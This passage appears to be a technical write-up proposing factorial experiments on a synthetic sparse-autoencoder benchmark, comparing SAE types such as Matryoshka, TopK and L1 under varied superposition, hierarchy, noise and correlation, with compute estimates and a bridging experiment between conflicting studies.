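Magnitude noise with a standard deviation of 2 removes only about 1% of firings per level of a tree. The experimenter also needs to turn off the default setting that multiplies a child's strength by its parent's. With that setting on, a nominal standard deviation of 2 becomes about 3 one level down the tree, so adding hierarchy would also add magnitude noise.

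To vary hierarchy, the design removes the trees from some cells but gives those cells the firing rates measured in the corresponding data with trees. Without this matching, removing the trees would stop gating and exclusion, which would raise the default L0 from 34 to about 59.

*Correlation.* The benchmark's own setting cannot produce strong correlations. It gives each feature $r$ random loadings with standard deviation $s$, where $r$ is the rank and $s$ the scale, so the typical correlation between two features' normal numbers is

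$$s^2\sqrt{r},$$

or 0.05 at the default. The generator shrinks all the loadings if any one feature's squared loadings add up to more than 0.99. With 16,384 features and a rank of 25, this should begin at a scale of about 0.13, and every higher setting then gives a typical correlation of about 0.08.

Decode Research's *Synthetic Data* has an example with 16 features in which the experimenter sets correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 directly. Thousands of features cannot all have strong random correlations with one another, so the worked design sorts them into groups of 32 and correlates features only within a group. Features from the same tree go in different groups. If two features in a group each fire on 1% of samples, a correlation of 0.5 means that each fires on 13% of the samples where the other fires, compared with 1.7% at a correlation of 0.08. In cells with trees, absent parents make correlated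 child features fire together less often, so the correlation setting in cells without trees should be lowered until features fire together equally often in both kinds of cell.

### The cells

| Cell | Dimensions | Data L0 | Magnitude noise | Trees | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 24 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 384 | 24 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 768 | 48 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 384 | 48 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
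| 5 | 768 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 384 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 768 | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 384 | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 768 | 24 | 0.5 | 128 | 0 |
| 10 | 384 | 24 | 0.5 | 128 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 768 | 48 | 0.5 | 128 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 384 | 48 | 0.5 | 128 | 0 |
| 13 | 768 | 24 | 2 | 128 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 384 | 24 | 2 | 128 | 0 |
| 15 | 768 | 48 | 2 | 128 | 0 |
| 16 | 384 | 48 | 2 | 128 | 0.5 |
| Centre | 543 | 34 | 1 | 64 | 0.25 |

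This is the resolution V half fraction with E = ABCD. The other half would have the same resolution, but only this one includes the cell with every property at its harder level.

### Seeds, model and cost

The three seeds in each cell should be three dictionaries, each with its own data and starting weights. All five SAE types train on the same data for a given dictionary, which makes each dictionary a block. Cells with the same number of dimensions can reuse the same three dictionaries.

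For each pair of SAE types, the experimenter takes the difference $\Delta$ between their scores and fits

$$\Delta = b_0 + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \text{noise},$$

where each $x_i$ is −1 or +1. That is 16 coefficients from 48 differences. If $\Delta$ varies between dictionaries with a standard deviation of 0.01, each effect has a standard error of $2 \times 0.01/\sqrt{48} \approx 0.003$. The centre cell shows whether the response bends between the levels.

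F1 and MCC are the main responses, but MCC needs two reference values in each cell. One is the score of random directions, which rises with superposition. The other is the highest score that 4,096 latents can realistically reach. Chanin trained a decoder of that width on the true feature strengths of the default data, in effect giving it a perfect encoder, and its MCC was only about 0.87. A likely reason is that the decoder's directions absorb part of the rarer features that fire together with the ones it represents. If all features fired independently, this would not happen, and the limit should be close to 1. Hierarchy and correlation can therefore lower the MCC of even an SAE that detects every feature perfectly.

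Training five types of SAE with three seeds each in 16 cells produces 240 SAEs. At 15 to 20 minutes each, they take 60 to 80 hours on one H100 GPU, and the centre cell adds 4 to 5 hours. The full grid of 32 cells would take 120 to 160 hours.

Running the centre cell first helps to decide between the full grid and the fraction. If scores there hardly differ between the three dictionaries, one dictionary per cell may be enough. The full grid then needs only 160 SAEs and 40 to 53 hours, less than the fraction with three seeds. Its effect estimates are slightly less precise, but none are aliased. If three seeds are necessary, the fraction is the better start for estimating effects. The full grid is still the better choice for ruling out a reversal between SAE types, since a reversal could occur in a cell that the fraction leaves out.

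### Whether Matryoshka SAEs lead everywhere

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and MCC in nearly all their tests. To test this claim, one can subtract the highest F1 among the other SAE types from Matryoshka's F1 in each cell. A negative difference for all three dictionaries in any one cell would overturn the claim. The eight cells without the hierarchy are the most interesting, because all the published tests on this benchmark kept it.

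Results from another generator suggest that the lead depends on the generator. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types on data with independent features. When all features were equally frequent, Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of them, no better than BatchTopK. When frequencies varied widely, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all recovered between 7% and 9%. TopK did best in both cases. Unlike BatchTopK, it keeps exactly $k$ latents on every sample.

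Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench itself, where Matryoshka had the lowest average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents.

| SAE type | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

The two studies probably did not measure the same thing, though their results appear to contradict each other. Korznikov and colleagues report using the settings of their own synthetic test, where SAEs had 3,200 latents. With so few latents, an average over all 16,384 features could not reach 0.825. Even if every latent pointed midway between about five perpendicular features, the average would be only 0.44. So either the SAEs had more than 3,200 latents or the average was over latents instead of features. Chanin's 35 SAEs on the same data had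 MCC scores from 0.56 to 0.79. In the table, JumpReLU and BatchTopK also fall below that range, so the low scores are not specific to Matryoshka.

The table is therefore weak evidence against Matryoshka but a good reason to include TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test. Adding it as a sixth type means training 48 more SAEs, which takes 12 to 16 hours.

The choice of L0 could also reduce Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK. On the default data, the lead in F1 shrinks from 0.15 at an L0 of 25 to 0.04 at an L0 of 20. If each type used its own best L0, the lead would be at most 0.06, because Matryoshka's highest F1 is about 0.88 and BatchTopK reaches at least 0.82. Training these two types at a second, lower L0 in every cell would add 96 SAEs and 24 to 32 hours.

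Matryoshka's lead will likely shrink a lot on data without a hierarchy, and if the experiment includes TopK, the lead will more likely than not reverse in at least one cell. It will probably survive on hierarchical data with weak correlations and moderate noise.

### Correlation strength and rank

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected that superposition and hierarchy made the effects of correlation look small, but the correlations may have been too weak. They set the scale as high as 0.25, but the shrinking described above would have kept the typical correlation at or below 0.08.

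The new design tests the claim with much stronger correlations. The main effect of correlation will probably be large enough to matter, because earlier research found that SAEs mix correlated features into one latent. The published result would still hold for weak correlations.

To test whether superposition and hierarchy hide the effect of correlation, the experimenter needs to measure that effect in 768 dimensions without trees. Cells 1, 3, 5 and 7 meet those conditions, and two of them have correlated features. But in these four cells alone, the effect of correlation is aliased with the interaction between data sparsity and magnitude noise. Running the four missing combinations would separate the two effects, and would require 60 SAEs, or 15 to 20 hours. If correlation then lowers F1 much more in these eight cells than elsewhere, superposition and hierarchy do hide its effect.

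The published test of correlation rank has a different problem, in that it also changed the strength of the correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the rank from 1 to 100 at a scale of 0.075 and write that rank does not change correlation strength, but by their formula the typical correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.056. The test still found practically no effect, which is reasonable evidence that neither rank nor strength matters in this weak range, but it did not cover strong correlations.

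A fair test would compare many small groups of features with a few large ones at the same strong correlation. With large groups, the number of active features should vary more from sample to sample. That might hurt TopK more than BatchTopK, because TopK cannot vary its number of active latents. This effect is plausible, but the published data give no reason to expect it. The test needs only two cells, so it can wait until the main design has shown that strong correlation matters.

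### The L1 type's lead with noisy strengths

The standard L1 type had the best MCC when magnitude noise was high. The published test went up to a noise level of 10, but the 16 cells stop at 2, so they may not show this lead. If they don't, that would not refute the claim.

Testing the claim requires two extra cells to separate the effect of noisy firing strengths from the effect of lost firings. One cell repeats the published setting of 10, where about a third of the firings become zero and the strengths of the rest have a standard deviation of about 0.7 times their mean. The other draws strengths from a log-normal distribution with the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, which removes no firings. In both cells, the SAE's L0 should be three quarters of the data's measured L0. The result to compare is the L1 type's lead in MCC over the best other SAE type.

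If the lead appears in both cells, noisy strengths are enough to cause it. If it appears only in the first, lost firings are the more likely cause, although the two distributions also differ in shape. If it disappears in both, the SAEs' unsuitable L0 probably caused it. Two cells with 15 SAEs each take 7.5 to 10 hours. The result is hard to predict because nobody has a good explanation for the lead.

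### The gap to supervised probes

The best SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested had an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression classifiers, or *probes*. They describe the gap as a real limitation of current SAE designs. Later work has closed the gap on the default data.

In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes running Anthropic's model Claude in a loop where it proposed a change to the SAE, trained it and wrote up the result. Within about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was an encoder based on a 2010 paper. The encoder computes which part of the activation the current latents leave unexplained, uses this to correct them, and repeats these steps a few times. With too many repetitions, explained variance rose but the latents matched the true features less well, similar to what happens with Matching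 Pursuit.

A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method that removes active latents that contribute too little to the reconstruction. If that figure is right, the probes' F1 is not an upper limit. Each probe reads one feature from a weighted sum of the activation, whereas an SAE that refines its first estimate can subtract interference from other features.

Part of the original gap may also come from how the thresholds were set. The probes had a separate threshold for each feature, chosen from 499 candidates to maximize F1 on labelled samples, while the SAEs' latents counted as firing whenever they were above zero. Choosing a threshold for each latent in the same way would show how much of the gap this difference explains, without training new SAEs.

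It is not yet known whether the improved SAE performs about as well as the probes on other data. Chanin suspects that Claude over-optimised for this one synthetic model, and plans to test a set of models with different properties. The 16 cells could serve as that set. Adding the improved SAE would require 48 more training runs, and each cell would also need its own probes. The SAE will probably trail the probes by more than a few points again in some of the harder cells, because every design choice was made on data from a single cell. It could still beat the ordinary Matryoshka SAE in most of them.

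### Two studies that recovered few features

Korznikov et al. and Plascencia both found SAEs that reconstruct activations fairly well or almost perfectly but recover few true features. The two studies differ in nearly every setting, so neither clearly confirms the other.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 256 in 64 |
| Data L0 | 20 | 8, falling to 4.1 with nesting |
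| Firing rates | All 0.6%, or spread over four orders of magnitude | 3.1%; nested children 0.1% |
| Hierarchy | None | None to all pairs |
| SAE types | TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Standard L1 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 128, 256 or 512 |
| SAE's L0 | 20, the same as the data's | Not controlled |
| A feature counts as recovered if | Any latent has a cosine above 0.8 | It has its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95 |
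| Highest recovery | 99.9% (TopK, equal rates) | 4.6% |

The two studies together are an unplanned experiment with a very poor design. About nine factors change at once between the two main data sets, so we can't tell which of them matter, although some arithmetic narrows the possibilities.

The data of Korznikov and colleagues are harder than Plascencia's data without nesting in one important respect, which is that they have more interference. By the interference formula, its standard deviation is about 46% of a feature's average strength, compared with 36% in Plascencia's data. By the formula used earlier for the limits of sparse recovery, the standard optimisation method should handle about 14 active features in Korznikov and colleagues' data, which have 20, and about 17 in Plascencia's, which have 8. TopK still learned almost all the directions in the harder data, so difficult data are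 unlikely to be the main reason for the failures in Plascencia's grid.

The number of active latents is a better candidate. Multiplying the published densities of Plascencia's first ten cells by the number of latents gives 75 to 123 active latents per sample in a 64-dimensional space. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct almost any activation, whatever features it has learned. This would explain near-perfect reconstruction with almost no recovery. It does not explain why BatchTopK failed in the other study, where the SAE's L0 matched the data's.

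The recovery rate also depends heavily on the criterion for recovery. In the best of Plascencia's cells with 256 latents, 0.5% of features had their own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, but 9% had some latent with a cosine of at least 0.90. Still more would pass a threshold of 0.8. Shi and colleagues similarly warn against treating percentages from different generators and matching rules as if they measured the same recovery rate.

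Adding more published studies to the comparison doesn't necessarily help. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) used TopK SAEs on 512 features in 256 dimensions, with correlated groups of features. They state that 36 features are active per sample and set $k$ to 36. But under their formulas, each sample draws three features from one group, which would make the data's L0 3. Without a measured L0, it is unclear whether their SAEs had the right number of active latents or 12 times too many.

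Their results do contain a warning about seeds. Some training runs produced about 15 latents that matched no true feature, others produced about 5, and none fell in between. Three seeds could easily all land in the same group. Two SAEs also often agreed on these false latents, so agreement did not mean that the latents were real.

### A bridging experiment

A *bridging experiment* starts from the settings of two conflicting studies and crosses the differences most likely to matter. For these two, four factors are a sensible start:

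| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Data | Korznikov and colleagues' with equal firing rates; Plascencia's without nesting |
| SAE type | Standard L1; BatchTopK; TopK |
| SAE's L0 | Same as the data's (20 or 8); 1.2 times the number of dimensions (120 or 77) |
| Training length | 200,000 steps; 2 million steps |

The design has 24 cells with three dictionaries each, for a total of 72 SAEs. Every SAE has as many latents as the data have features. The experimenter can score each SAE by both recovery criteria without training more SAEs. To reach the target L0 with the L1 type, the experimenter can adjust the penalty during training, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did. This may be difficult on Plascencia's data, where a stronger penalty did not always produce fewer active latents.

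Training length belongs in the design because an SAE can keep learning after its loss curve flattens. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the directions learned from different seeds kept growing more similar for over 1,000 epochs. Plascencia doubled the training in one cell without any benefit, which makes undertraining a less likely explanation there but does not rule it out for a longer run or another L0.

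If TopK recovers most of Plascencia's features at an L0 of 8 but few at 77, that would support the idea that too many active latents caused the failure. The L1 results at the same two levels would show whether the SAE type matters as well. If BatchTopK fails on one data set and succeeds on the other at matched L0, the next step is to separately vary the properties that differ between the data sets, starting with the number of features per dimension. If all three types fail on Plascencia's data at both L0 levels and both training lengths, those data must be harder than the interference formula suggests.

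The most likely result is that TopK recovers most features in both data sets at matched L0. Researchers could then vary nesting in cells where SAEs succeed. Plascencia's grid contained no such cells. The networks are small, so the whole experiment should take less than a day on one GPU.

### Nobody knows which levels are realistic

The strongest objection to all these experiments is that nobody knows which levels resemble a real language model, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge about their own benchmark. An experiment could precisely estimate interactions that occur only in combinations of levels no real model has. The average over 16 cells would then be a worse guide to real models than the result from one well-guessed combination.

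Two results give the objection empirical support. Chanin reports that the improved encoder seemed to break on language models at the setting that worked best on synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues found no sign that TopK's large advantage carried over to real activations. On those activations, TopK SAEs whose directions were held close to their random starting values scored about as well on standard tests as TopK SAEs trained normally. That could mean that TopK also fails to find real features, or that the tests cannot show whether it finds them.

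This objection arguably applies even more to the usual practice, because the default configuration is also a guess and tests that vary one property at a time stay close to it. If the same SAE type wins in all 16 cells and the centre, a user has less need to know the true levels, at least within the tested ranges. If the winner changes, researchers can use the fitted model to identify which properties are responsible and try to measure those first in real models. For example, if only hierarchy changes the winner, uncertainty about the correlation level matters little when choosing an SAE type.

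We also know something about which levels are realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a model with at least 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion features would have a mean maximum cosine below 0.1. Both levels in the 16-cell design are above 0.1, so they suit small models better than large ones. If superposition affects the ranking, researchers should run a few cells with 1,536 dimensions, where the mean maximum cosine is about 0.11, before giving any advice about large models.

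Researchers could also give less weight to cells that fail to reproduce patterns known from real models, such as a higher SAE L0 raising recall but lowering precision. This only works with patterns that are not in dispute. Keeping only the cells where Matryoshka SAEs do well, because they do well on language models, would make any test of their advantage circular. Many cells would probably reproduce the known patterns, so this check can exclude some levels but not identify the right ones.

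These replies don't help with properties that the generator lacks. Some real features are curved, such as the circle for days of the week, and varying the generator's existing settings will not produce them. Researchers could add the share of curved features as a sixth factor, but they would first need a recovery score that works for both curved and linear features, because MCC compares each latent with a single true direction and a circle does not have one.
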